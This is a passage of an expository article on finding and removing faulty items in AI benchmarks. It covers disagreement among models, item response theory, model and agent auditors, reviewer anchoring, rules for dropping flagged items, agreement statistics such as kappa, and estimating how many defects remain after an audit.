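Unanimous disagreement with the answer key is also much weaker evidence that the key is wrong when the questions are hard for the models. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), eight candidate answers agreed from the start on 29% of questions in MedXpertQA, a difficult medical benchmark. The key contradicted 79.0% of those unanimous answers, compared with 13.4% on the easier MedQA. It is far more likely that the models shared mistakes on MedXpertQA than that most of those keys were wrong.

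Because models share mistakes, several models provide less evidence than the same number of independent experts. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) looked at three models' answers to questions about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64–74% of cases. The figure fell to 26–27% when the researchers shuffled the answers between questions.

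Teams can add a step to separate likely label errors from the models' own errors. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, studied 1,749 items that ask whether a document supports a statement. At least one of four models disagreed with the label on 40% of them. Three model judges then assessed the reasoning behind the disagreements, and the researchers kept an item for human review only if all three approved. This left 344 items.

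Annotators found that 117 of the 344 items were mislabelled and 159 were ambiguous, so 80% had a real problem. The models were wrong on the other 68. Each annotator took about four minutes per item, or 23 hours for the 344 items. Reviewing the whole set at that pace would take 117 hours. Nobody reviewed the other 1,405 items in this way, so the number of faults that the method missed is unknown.

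Even a simple version can be useful for a small test. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked every multiple-choice statistics question that at most one model had answered correctly. Two of these questions, both from a high-school exam, had wrong keys. The others were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question.

### Abnormal response patterns

Simple counts of disagreement don't show which models disagree. As with the distractor statistics, an item that the strongest models get wrong and weaker ones get right is worth reviewing. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) look for such patterns in a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, marking correct responses 1 and wrong ones 0.

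Reporting a single average score assumes that one overall ability explains most of a model's results. If so, models that get one item right should be more likely to get any other item right. Truong and colleagues test this with three statistics, all of which should be positive for a sound item:

- The item-total correlation is the correlation between the marks on an item and the models' total scores.
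- The tetrachoric correlation compares two items. It treats each right or wrong mark as the result of a hidden, continuous level of performance being above or below a threshold, and estimates the correlation between the two hidden levels. Averaging over all the other items gives one figure per item.
- The item scalability score adds up how strongly an item varies together with every other item, and compares the sum with what chance would produce.

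For a pair of items, let $a$ be the number of models that get both right, $b$ the number that get only the first right, $c$ the number that get only the second right, and $d$ the number that get neither. The tetrachoric correlation is positive if $ad$ is larger than $bc$. Suppose 80 models take two sound items, with $a = 40$, $b = 10$, $c = 10$ and $d = 20$. Then $ad = 800$ and $bc = 100$, so the correlation is positive. If the second item's key is wrong, the counts might be 20, 35, 20 and 5. Then $ad = 100$ and $bc = 700$, so the correlation is negative.

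In each of nine benchmarks, experts reviewed the 50 items ranked most suspicious by average tetrachoric correlation. The highest flaw rate in any benchmark was 84%, with real flaws in 42 of the 50 items. That rate applies only to the items at the top of the ranking.

None of the three statistics found all 88 GSM8K questions that earlier reviewers had marked as invalid, and each picked out a different set. Flagging a question when any of the statistics was suspicious found more of the 88 than flagging it only when all three were, but a smaller share of the flagged questions were invalid. An expert guided by the method also found 16 invalid questions that the earlier review had missed.

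These methods need results from many different models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training tend to make the same errors. A sound item can have a negative correlation if the benchmark mixes unrelated skills. If every model gets an item right, or every model gets it wrong, its scores don't vary, so no correlation can be calculated. These statistics could not flag the 107 medical questions that all twelve models missed if only those models had taken the test.

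Item response theory, another method from educational testing, estimates how the chance of a correct response changes with ability. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses the curve

$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

where $P$ is the chance that a model of ability $\theta$ matches the key, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The item's difficulty is $b$, and $a$ measures how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. The chance of matching the key is close to $c$ for a very weak model and close to $d$ for a very strong one. (These letters have nothing to do with the counts above.)

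For a sound item, $d$ should be close to 1. If the key is wrong, strong models find the right answer and are marked wrong, so $d$ is low. The audit fits the curve to each item twice, with $d$ fixed at 1 and then at 0. When $d$ is 0, the chance of matching the key falls as ability rises. The audit flags an item if this falling curve fits the results better, and ranks the flagged items by how much better it fits. A sound item that only the best models can solve has a rising curve, so the method can distinguish it from an item with a wrong key.

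The researchers applied this method to 114 models and seven benchmarks. Of the 200 highest-ranked items, 95% were mislabelled. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. But there were more than 18,000 unflagged items, so the method missed about 550 faulty items and found about 710. GPT-5.4 produced the reference labels behind these figures by combining several strong models' judgments, so a mistake that the models shared could count as an error in the answer key.

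Ranking items by how many of the ten strongest models disagreed with the key is simpler and did nearly as well in the top 200, with a precision of 91.5%. Counting disagreements across all the models reduced precision to 73.5%. A team without the expertise to fit these curves can therefore get much of the benefit by counting disagreements among only the strongest models.

### Model judges and auditing agents

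A language model can also look for faults by reading the questions. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the first 100 GSM8K questions, with their answer keys and some models' responses, and it identified invalid questions with 98% precision. About 30 of the 100 were invalid. Nearly all of those had a fault in the grader, which could accept "$7" but mark "$7.00" wrong, and a reviewer who read only the question and key would not have noticed it.

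For more complicated tasks, the judge can be an agent that opens files and runs commands. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, called Auto Benchmark Audit. One agent collects a task's instructions, files and tests. Another looks for faults in the instructions, the marking and the environment in which the task runs. It rates each fault's severity and cites the file that contains it, which should help a reviewer check the finding faster.

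The tool flagged major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The rate ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety. These flags are not confirmed defects, but when people checked 56 of the major findings, they fully confirmed 73%, or 91% including partial matches. The tool also misses faults. It fully identified 14 of the 21 issues that maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had independently fixed.

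The researchers ran the audit on eight benchmarks, both with and without records of models attempting the tasks. When the agent had only the task files, it flagged about half of the major issues that it found with the records.

A model may be more likely to call a question defective if it is told that every other model missed it. Nananukul and Kejriwal guarded against this in an audit of 612 questions from their medical benchmarks, which they published in November 2026. They shuffled together the 445 questions that only some of the leading models had answered correctly, the 107 that every model had missed, and 60 drawn at random from those that every model had answered correctly. The auditor saw the question, options and key, but not the group or any model's answer. It chose its own answer before judging the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, examined every question the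 auditor flagged.

| Group | Questions | Flagged at first | Flags kept | Share of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models disagree | 445 | 68 | 60 | 13% |
| Missed by all twelve | 107 | 68 | 65 | 61% |
| Solved by all twelve | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The two groups of questions also had different kinds of fault. Among the flags that stood, the key was wrong for 18 of the questions that every model missed, but for only 4 of the disputed ones. Of the 60 flags on disputed questions, 39 were for ambiguity or another flaw in the question. Good models tend to agree with each other when the key is wrong, but they can give different answers when the question is ambiguous.

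Removing all 125 flagged questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left their ranking unchanged, except for breaking a tie between two of them. The defects therefore mattered for judging how close the models are to perfect scores, but hardly at all for ranking them.

The auditor was a model, Claude Opus 5.5, and no clinician has confirmed the flags. Hiding the groups prevents one kind of bias, but the auditor may still make the same mistakes as the models it is indirectly judging. Finding no faults in the 60 solved questions is therefore only weak evidence that they are sound, because if all twelve models and the key share a mistake, the auditor may share it too.

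Using an auditor from another company doesn't necessarily solve this. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) compared judges from two model families, Qwen and Gemma. Both were wrong on 124 claims and gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of them.

Telling a model to argue the other side may not help much either. In *Unanimously Wrong*, an instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. Evidence against the answers changed 14.0–26.5% of the wrong ones and only 3.3–5.5% of the correct ones. A model auditor is probably more useful if it has a textbook or guideline to check the answer key against.

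### How an item was made

Most of these signals depend on models' answers, which a team may not have before release. Without those answers, a team can still use how an item was made as a sign of risk, because one faulty production step can damage many items in the same way.

*Are We Done with MMLU?* describes parsing mistakes in which the original source gives the answer as B but MMLU records it as C. Truong and colleagues found MMLU questions that had lost their correct option when someone cut the options from five to four. In a Thai exam benchmark, software probably introduced an error into an answer option by misreading the Thai numeral for seven as the similar-looking numeral for three.

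Rules for generating items can also cause faults. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* gives the example of RM-Bench, which tests whether models can recognise the better of two responses. One of its templates pairs a very short response, marked as better in the answer key, with a detailed one that contains a deliberate flaw. The short response may leave out so much that the detailed one is better despite the flaw.

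When reviewers trace a fault to one step in making the benchmark, they should look for it in every item that went through that step. Those items are now more likely to be defective, and a short program may find the remaining cases. Reviewers should also give higher priority to items that were selected because models got them wrong, since this selection raises the share of defective items.

Error rates can vary widely by subject or source, even within one benchmark. The MMLU-Redux reviewers found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed, but estimated an error rate of about 6.5% for MMLU as a whole. A team could first review a small random sample from each subject or source to find where to focus the rest of its review.

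### Keeping some reviews for low-risk items

All of these signals miss defects, so a team shouldn't review only the items they flag. In the example of 1,000 items, ranked review included no items from the low-risk stratum, which makes up 60% of the benchmark. Moving 40 of the 200 reviews there from the middle stratum reduces the expected number of defects found from 30.4 to 28.2, but it gives the team its only direct information about that stratum.

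Forty reviews are usually enough to reveal a large error in the team's estimate of that stratum's defect rate. If 1% of its items are defective, as the team believes, reviewers have a 73% chance of finding no defects and a 4% chance of finding two or more. If the true rate is 10%, the chance of finding none is only 4%, and the benchmark contains 114 defects instead of 60. Forty reviews can't reliably detect smaller errors, because reviewers would still find nothing 38% of the time if the true rate were 3%.

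The team has to choose the 40 items at random from the stratum, or the results won't represent the rest of it. It should also mix them in with the other 160 and hide from reviewers which are which, as Nananukul and Kejriwal did. Reviewers who know that an item is supposed to be low-risk may read it less carefully.

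## How reviewers judge and when a doubtful question is dropped

Once a team has chosen which items to review, the number of defects it removes depends on how the reviewers reach their verdicts and what the team does when a reviewer is unsure or two reviewers disagree.

### Who reviews and what they see first

Reviewers need to know the subject well enough to notice a wrong answer key, and experience in checking questions doesn't replace that knowledge. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) describes a program that writes questions in five fields, including finance, history and biochemistry. Each question describes something without naming it, and the test-taker must identify it, look up figures about it and do a calculation. The seven reviewers each had over five years' experience in work such as evaluating question-answering systems. Pairs of reviewers agreed least often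 in biochemistry, where they disputed points such as whether a compound is "naturally sourced" from a plant. The researchers concluded that subject experts would help most with such questions.

Reviewers also need to apply the criteria in the same way. They can learn to by judging the same practice items and discussing their differences, much as the reviewers of the UK public health questions did in their first round. In *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for programs that mark answers, annotators took disputed cases to the team that set the standards, agreed on a verdict and added typical cases to the guidelines. But reviewers who settle on one reading of a question will also share any mistake in it. After the practice items, they should therefore judge each item alone and record a verdict before discussing it.

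As in the earlier checks, reviewers should answer the question before they see the key, and they should see other reviewers' notes and models' answers last. This order reduces anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what short texts reveal about the people who wrote them, showed annotators a model's labels only after they had made their own judgments. The labels were still useful at that stage. For example, the model had correctly labelled the Italian remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign of a vegetarian speaker, which annotators had overlooked.

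### Approving a key and reaching it unaided

A reviewer might see the original clinic item with its key, 38, and the writer's calculation. Because the arithmetic is correct, the reviewer may approve the item without noticing that 50 fits another reading of the question. A reviewer who answers before seeing the key and calculation might choose 50, and the mismatch would expose the fault. If that reviewer chooses 38, the match is better evidence for the key than an approval, because the reviewer could easily have chosen a different answer.

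In *Posthoc Verification and the Fallibility of the Ground Truth*, Ding, Botzer and Weninger (2021) studied what happens when people check existing answers. Their task was entity linking, which means marking the names in a text and linking each one to the right Wikipedia page. Benchmark builders usually have people add these links from scratch. The researchers instead showed paid online workers links from the human-made answer keys of eight datasets and from two models. Workers could approve, replace or remove each link.

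The workers approved the great majority of links. The researchers compared three workers' verdicts on the links that the key and both models had in common, and two or more workers declined to approve the link in fewer than 5% of cases. These links are probably easy ones, so some of this agreement is unsurprising. The models' links often had a higher approval rate than the keys' links, even though the models scored far lower when marked against those keys.

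Ding and colleagues conclude that the usual marking is too strict, because it counts reasonable links as wrong. Workers approved many links that led to a different page from the one in the key. If reviewers would approve either of two answers, their approval of the key doesn't show that it is the only right one. The researchers point to the default effect, people's tendency to accept the option in front of them. Approving a link also took less work than replacing it, which required searching for a better page.

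In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) had people review a benchmark in two ways. Each question is whether an image breaks a given set of content rules, so the right answer can change with the rules. For example, a medical site may allow a picture that a family site would block. In the first kind of review, people saw the image and the rules and gave their own answer. In the second, they also saw the benchmark's answer and judged whether it was reasonable.

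| Part of the benchmark | Reviewers' own answer matched the key | Reviewers approved the key when shown it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules like those used in training | 88% | 95% |
| New rules | 90% | 95% |

Reviewers contradicted the answer key on 10–12% of questions when they couldn't see it, but objected to only 5% when they could. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of the task. A small clause in the rules can reverse the answer, so a person can easily misjudge an image that has the right label. Reviewers may also have accepted some wrong labels once they had seen them. The percentages fit both explanations, and both are probably partly true. Separating them would require checking each question on which the reviewers' own answers differed from the key against the rules.

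*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) gives more direct evidence that suggestions influence people. Its experiment compared 410 annotators doing subjective labelling tasks with and without labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions made annotators more confident but not faster, and the annotators adopted many of them. When the researchers used the resulting labels as the answer key, models' scores on some labels rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect may be smaller for benchmark questions, which usually have firmer answers. But when a model drafts a benchmark's answer key and people approve it, the key may still favour that model.

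Seeing the answer key can also make reviewers too harsh. *A Guide for Manual Annotation of Scientific Imagery* (2025) notes that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what fits one's beliefs, can lead a reviewer to overlook inaccurate labels or reject acceptable ones.

Some teams show the labels anyway. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) tried both methods for labelling the emotions in short texts. Two annotators first corrected a model's labels on 40 texts, with 70–80% agreement between them and the model. They then worked without the model's labels, before the team returned to correcting them for another 160 texts. If answering every item unaided would take too long, a team can have reviewers do so for a random sample and compare the results with those for the items where reviewers saw the key.

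### Dropping an item on one flag or on a majority

When several reviewers judge the same item, the team needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Suppose three reviewers independently judge 1,000 items, 50 of them defective. Each reviewer flags 70% of the defective items and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

If the team drops every item that anyone flags, a defective item stays in only if all three reviewers miss it. This happens 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time, so the team catches 97.3% of the defects. A sound item stays in only if nobody flags it, which happens 0.95³ = 85.7% of the time, so the team loses 14.3% of the sound items. If it takes two flags to drop an item, the team catches 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of the defects. It loses only 0.7% of the sound items, because two reviewers rarely flag the same sound item by chance.

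| Drop an item if it is flagged by | Defects caught | Defects left, of 50 | Sound items lost, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reviewer | 97.3% | 1 | 135 |
| At least two reviewers | 78.4% | 11 | 7 |
| All three reviewers | 34.3% | 33 | 0 |

Dropping every question that any reviewer flags removes about nine more defective questions than the majority rule does, but also almost 130 more sound ones. That is a reasonable tradeoff if a model drafts the questions and can easily replace them, but a poor one if each question took an expert a day to write.

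The value of removing those nine defects also depends on how the team will use the benchmark. If a model answers 98% of the sound items correctly and matches the key on 20% of the defective ones, defects account for about 31% of its failures after the majority rule and about 6% after the any-flag rule. That drop makes claims about individual failures much more reliable, but it hardly affects a comparison between models with very different scores.

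A compromise is to have an adjudicator with more time review every item that has at least one flag. In the example, there are 184 such items. Suppose the adjudicator recognises 90% of the defects among them and wrongly rejects 5% of the sound items. About six defects remain, and the team loses about seven sound items. The majority rule loses the same number of sound items and leaves almost twice as many defects, but adjudication takes 184 extra reviews. For the DRBencher questions, the first author was the adjudicator, and checked the source data and wrote down a reason for each verdict. An adjudicator from outside the team would have been more independent.

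### Defects that every reviewer misses

The calculations above assume that reviewers miss different defects. Suppose instead that every reviewer misses the same 10 of the 50 defects, and that each still flags 70% of the other 40. The any-flag rule then leaves about 11 defects instead of 1, and the majority rule leaves about 19.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind doesn't solve this. With ten reviewers and the any-flag rule, all 10 invisible defects would remain, and the team would lose 40% of its sound items.

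Reviewers can all miss the same defect because they have the same training, lack the same specialist knowledge or see the same incomplete evidence. They may also all read an ambiguous question in the same way, as the annotators of the questions about company accounts probably did. To find such defects, a team needs a reviewer who differs from the others in a relevant way, such as a specialist or someone with access to the full source.

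Defects can survive even a careful process. For *Knowledge After Collapse*, a study of how models respond to false corrections, two authors independently checked 690 questions on 12 points without knowing how any model had answered. They settled their disagreements and accepted 462 questions. The team later removed five of those questions after a quality check found mistaken verdicts on them.

### What agreement statistics measure

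Teams often report how well their reviewers agreed as evidence that the review was reliable. The most common statistic is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two reviewers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each flagged items at random at their usual rate. Krippendorff's alpha, another common statistic, also corrects for chance and gives similar values in simple cases.

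When defects are rare, two reviewers who pass almost everything will agree on almost everything by chance. Kappa can then be low even if the reviewers are good. The table shows two of the reviewers from the example on two benchmarks with different numbers of defects.

| | 50 defects in 1,000 items | 500 defects in 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the item | 27 | 246 |
| Only one flags it | 111 | 258 |
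| Neither flags it | 862 | 496 |
| Agreement | 89% | 74% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 85% | 53% |
| Kappa | 0.27 | 0.45 |

The reviewers are equally skilled in both columns. They agree more often when defects are rare, yet their kappa is much lower.

In *Knowledge After Collapse*, the two reviewers agreed on whether the listed answer was correct for 99.3% of the questions, but kappa was −0.001. They disagreed on only about five questions, and kappa is close to zero whenever reviewers flag very few items and never the same ones. The paper therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, which was 0.993 and whose estimate of chance agreement is less sensitive to rare defects.

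A high AC1 can hide a real problem, though. When the same reviewers judged whether each question had a single unambiguous answer, they agreed 77.0% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.743 and a kappa of −0.038. The negative kappa means they agreed slightly less often than chance would predict. They disagreed on about 159 questions and can rarely have objected to the same one. Here the low kappa correctly indicates that the reviewers had no shared idea of what counts as ambiguous.

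The DRBencher review is a less extreme case. Two reviewers judged each of 159 questions and agreed on 76.1%, with an alpha of 0.30. The researchers cite 0.667 as the minimum for relying on such labels without adjudication. They attribute the low alpha partly to the rarity of errors, which affected 20–25% of the questions, and partly to judgment calls. Of the 38 disagreements, 33 involved either an ambiguous question or one in which the model had exaggerated or invented a claim. For instance, a question might describe a compound as produced by an organism when the source data recorded only that it was found there. Only four disagreements were about out-of-date figures, which are easier to check.

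Rarity probably explains little of this result. An alpha of 0.30 with 38 disagreements implies roughly these counts:

| Verdicts on the 159 questions | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Both reviewers object | 16 |
| Only one objects | 38 |
| Neither objects | 105 |

Two independent reviewers would produce these counts if 24% of the questions were defective and each reviewer found about 63% of the defects and wrongly flagged about 9% of the sound questions. If half the questions were defective, the same reviewers' kappa would still be only about 0.31. Alpha was therefore low mainly because the reviewers often disagreed.

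The counts are also more useful than alpha for choosing a rule. The reviewers disagreed so often that dropping a question on any objection would have removed about 34% of the 159 questions, while requiring two objections would have removed about 10%. The first author's adjudication rejected 86 of the full set of 354 questions, or 24%. A team that reports an agreement statistic should therefore also report how many questions both reviewers flagged, how many only one flagged and how many neither flagged.

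### Repairing items until they all pass

Many teams repair faulty items and review them again. *RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 240 tasks in which an AI agent must find and apply rules, such as tax rules, using information spread across several files. Two annotators solved each task independently, then judged whether it was answerable, had only one answer, followed the rules correctly, was consistent across its files and was hard enough.

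Of the 240 tasks, 184 (76.7%) passed on every point at first, and 228 (95.0%) passed after one round of revision. Yuan and colleagues kept revising the tasks that failed until all 240 passed. The final 100% therefore shows that the team finished the process, but it is not an independent measurement of the tasks' quality.

Defective tasks could remain in the benchmark despite its final pass rate of 100%. Suppose the 56 tasks that failed the first review were all defective, and that the annotators had found 70% of the defective tasks. Then 80 tasks would have been defective, and 24 of them would have passed the first review. Only failed tasks were revised and checked again, so those 24 would still be in the finished benchmark, making up a tenth of it. Some repairs might also have introduced new faults that the annotators missed.

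The first-round pass rate is more informative, because the team had not yet selected or revised tasks in response to the verdicts. The annotators' agreement is also reassuring, with kappa between 0.85 and 0.93 on the five points even though only 8–20% of the tasks failed on each. But these figures describe the tasks before revision. To measure the quality of the finished benchmark, the team would have to get new reviewers to check a random sample of it and report the results before making any more repairs.

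### A strict rule for doubtful questions

*HLE-Verified* reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts first judged each question's problem, answer and explanation, and several models attempted each question eight times. The team's own experts then kept a question unchanged only if they considered both the problem and the answer sound. They kept 668 questions, or 27%, unchanged.

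The team then tried to repair the faulty questions. Two groups of experts independently proposed corrections, and a third group chose between them or combined them. Repairs had to preserve what the question was meant to test. The team revised and accepted 1,143 questions (46%). It could not settle the other 689 (28%), which it released as a separate "uncertain" set. Each has a note on the source of the doubt and the kind of expert who might resolve it.

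This conservative rule excluded a question unless the experts had positive evidence that the problem and answer were valid. Finding nothing wrong was not enough. A question counted as uncertain if the experts still disagreed about it, or if settling it would take unusual assumptions, an outside authority or knowledge that the team lacked. The experts could recheck a question because strong models repeatedly failed it, but they did not treat agreement among models as proof that the answer was right.

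The paper's summary puts the models' overall gain at 7 to 10 points, but the detailed results range from 7.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 11.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The seven models listed stayed in the same order, except that Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max were no longer tied.

Most models gained 30 to 40 points on questions with a corrected problem or answer, and about a quarter as much overall, as expected if about a quarter of the scored questions had been corrected and scores on the rest hardly changed. The overall gain therefore seems to come from the corrections rather than from leaving out doubtful questions.

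Higher scores don't prove that the corrections are right. Models also suggested repairs, and if the experts had favoured the models' answers, scores would rise even if those answers were wrong. The two independent expert groups reduce this risk. A stronger test would be to have an expert solve a sample of the revised questions without seeing the old answers, the new answers or the models' suggestions.

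### What conservative rules cost

*HLE-Verified* justifies its rule on the grounds that a flawed question can bias the results, whereas leaving out a valid one mainly reduces the benchmark's coverage. This argument is strong when the questions left out resemble those kept. Dropping 135 of 950 valid questions at random would make scores slightly less precise, but it would not systematically raise or lower them.

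Experts can verify a calculation more easily than an interpretation of a historical text, so a conservative rule for doubtful questions tends to favour subjects whose answers are easy to check. The HLE-Verified team repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. In other fields, questions that the experts did not accept unchanged usually went into the uncertain set.

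The doubtful questions were concentrated in certain fields. Among the questions the team did not accept unchanged, more than 92% of the problem statements in mathematics and in biology and medicine were valid. In physics, engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a mixed "other" category, only 22–30% were valid, and most of the rest were uncertain. A benchmark of only the accepted and revised questions would therefore give those fields less weight than the original did. A model weak in engineering could score higher simply because fewer engineering questions remained.

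*Knowledge After Collapse* shows a similar shift. Its 690 questions came from four older collections, and the share that passed the audit ranged from 43% for PopQA to 84% for NQ-Open. PopQA made up 32% of the questions before the audit and 21% after it.

The questions that passed were also easier for models. The researchers gave six models two differently worded versions of each of 300 questions. The models answered both versions correctly 21 percentage points more often when the question had passed the audit. Some of this gap is desirable, since a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question lowers scores unfairly. But the audit may also have removed some sound questions on obscure subjects, where both models and reviewers have trouble confirming the answer. We can't tell from the gap alone how much each effect contributed.

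Builders can limit the damage from removing questions by reporting the share removed in each subject and finding specialists for the subjects that lost the most. They can also give each subject its original weight in the overall score, although this doesn't help if the surviving questions in a subject are easier than the ones removed. Keeping doubtful questions in a separate set, as HLE-Verified does, lets researchers calculate scores with and without them. If a conclusion holds in both cases, the doubtful questions have little effect on it.

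Some teams use the word "conservative" for a rule with the opposite effect, under which they are slow to call an item broken, as in OpenAI's "conservative labeling" of coding tasks. Song and colleagues use the word in a related way for their image benchmark. If the models that describe an image can't settle whether it shows a weapon, for instance, the program "conservatively" works out the label as if there were no weapon, though in the end the models settled every such point. The difference between the two meanings can be large. In the example with three reviewers, a team that is conservative about calling items broken, and drops one only when all three reviewers flag it, leaves 33 of the 50 defects in the benchmark, while a team that is conservative about calling items sound, and drops one on any flag, leaves about one defect.

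## How many defects get past an audit

After an audit, a team can estimate how many defects remain by checking a random sample of the finished benchmark. The estimate depends on the size of the sample, how the team chose it and how many defects the reviewers miss. Re-audits of several well-known benchmarks show how far off these estimates can be.

### What a random sample can rule out

If reviewers check 150 randomly chosen items and find no defects, the rest of the benchmark could still contain some. When a share $p$ of all the items is defective, the chance of drawing 150 sound ones is about $(1-p)^{150}$. This chance drops to 5% when $p$ is 2.0%, so 2.0% is the 95% upper limit on the defect rate. For a clean sample of $n$ items, the limit is approximately $3/n$. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, a limit of 2% allows 20 defects, and lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 clean reviews.

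If reviewers find one defect in the 150, the limit rises from 2.0% to 3.1%. Papers often report a two-sided 95% interval instead. Because that interval also has a lower limit, its upper limit is slightly higher, at 2.4% for no defects and 3.7% for one. Comparing 2.0% with 3.7% would mix the two methods and exaggerate the effect of one defect.

In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found one defect in a sample of 150 questions from their benchmark. The benchmark has 959 multiple-choice questions and tests whether misleading passages change models' answers. Each question comes with a passage that supports the right answer, a true passage about a different year, place or person, and a false passage. Two annotators independently checked each sampled question. The defective question named Jamie Elliott, but two of its passages named James Harry Elliott, who might be someone else. One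 of the two annotators missed the mismatch, and a third annotator confirmed it.

The upper limit of 3.7% covers only the faults the annotators looked for. They checked whether each passage supported its intended answer, but they assumed the source facts were correct and did not fully check the distractors. A question could have passed even if an error in the source made its answer key wrong.

### Weighting an uneven sample

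The limit of 3.7% also assumes that every question was equally likely to be sampled. For MisleadQA, the team sampled 50 of the 192 questions about people or places that share a name, but only 30 of the 400 about minimum wages. The one defect was among the 50, so the estimated rate in that group is 2%. Because the group makes up a fifth of the benchmark, the weighted estimate for the whole benchmark is 0.4%, compared with an unweighted 0.67% (1 in 150).

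The sample provides much less information about the wage questions. Thirty clean reviews are compatible with a defect rate of up to 9.5%, or 38 of the 400 questions. The passages for these questions came from fixed templates, so a faulty template would probably have damaged many of them. Thirty reviews would likely have exposed a fault that widespread, but could easily have missed isolated ones.

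Weighting matters more when a team deliberately reviews risky items first. The general formula is

$$\hat{\rho} = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N} \times \frac{d_h}{n_h}$$

where $N$ is the number of items in the benchmark, $N_h$ is the number in stratum $h$, $n_h$ is the number reviewed there and $d_h$ is the number of defects found. The table applies it to the earlier example of 1,000 items, in which the team spent 200 reviews and reserved 40 of them for the low-risk stratum.

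| Stratum | Items | Reviewed | Defects found | Rate among reviewed | Estimated defects in stratum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 100 | 100 | 24 | 24% | 24 |
| Middle | 300 | 60 | 4 | 6.7% | 20 |
| Low risk | 600 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 28 | 14% | 44 |

The reviewers found defects in 14% of the items they read, but the weighted estimate for the whole benchmark is 4.4%. This estimate is sensitive to results in the low-risk stratum, where each of the 40 reviewed items represents 15 in the benchmark. A single defect among those 40 would raise the estimate to 5.9%.

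### Correcting for what reviewers miss

These figures include only the defects that reviewers notice. If reviewers catch 70% of defects and don't flag sound items, dividing by 0.7 corrects the estimate. The upper limit for one defect in 150 then rises from 3.7% to 5.2%. In the example with three strata, reviewers catch 80% of defects, so the estimate rises from 4.4% to 5.5%, or 55 defects. The team has removed 28 of them, which leaves an estimated 27 among the remaining 972 items, or 2.8%.

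If reviewers also flag some sound items, and nobody adjudicates the flags, the correction is

$$\rho = \frac{f-u}{s-u}$$

where $f$ is the share of items flagged, $s$ is reviewer sensitivity and $u$ is the share of sound items wrongly flagged. With a sensitivity of 70% and a false-flag rate of 5%, a team that sees flags on 8% of a random sample should estimate that 4.6% of the items are defective. More than half of the flags would be false.

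To use either correction, a team has to know how sensitive its reviewers are. It can estimate this by planting defects in some sound items, mixing those items into the review queue and counting how many the reviewers flag. If they flag 14 of 20, the estimated sensitivity is 70%, but with so few items the 95% interval runs from 46% to 88%. At a sensitivity of 46%, the 5.2% limit would rise to 8%.

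Planted defects also need to resemble real ones. A reviewer who knows the subject will easily notice a swapped letter in the answer key, but may still miss an ambiguously worded question or a gap in the evidence. Restoring faults that earlier reviewers found in the same benchmark is more realistic, though it leaves out the kinds of fault that nobody has noticed. The team has to remove all the planted defects before release.

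Another method compares two reviewers who have independently checked the same items. Suppose the first finds 30 defects, the second finds 24, and 16 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 16 of the first one's 30, or 53%. If that reviewer found the same share of all the defects, the 24 represent about 45 in total:

$$\frac{30 \times 24}{16} = 45$$

Together the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 16 = 38 defects, so they missed about 7. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

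The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to find the easy defects and miss the hard ones. For example, a benchmark might have 12 easy defects, which both reviewers find, and 54 hard ones, of which the first reviewer finds 18 and the second 12. If they find the hard ones independently, they should share 4 of them. The first reviewer has again found 30 defects and the second 24, with 16 in common, but the benchmark has 66 defects and the reviewers have missed 28. The estimate can also be too high, if the reviewers have different specialties and therefore find few of the same defects.

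The method works only on confirmed defects. Before the MisleadQA audit, two language models screened 1,100 candidate questions. One flagged 118 and the other 239, with 91 in common. Together they flagged 266 questions, and the formula would give an estimate of about 310 faulty ones. But a human reviewer did not confirm the problems in 155 of the 266, so that estimate would be far too high. The later human audit found a single defect, which was on only one annotator's list, and the formula can't give an estimate when the lists have nothing in common.

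### What accepted items can't reveal

Checking a sample of accepted questions lets us estimate how many bad questions were accepted, but not how many good ones were rejected. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search*, built a benchmark of 429 questions that tests, among other things, whether models recognise when they need to search for more evidence. Language models wrote and filtered the questions. Three annotators then judged 100 of the accepted questions and, by majority vote, found 94 usable. The 95% interval for the usable share is 87.4% to 97.8%, so between about 2% and 13% of the accepted questions were probably unusable by this standard.

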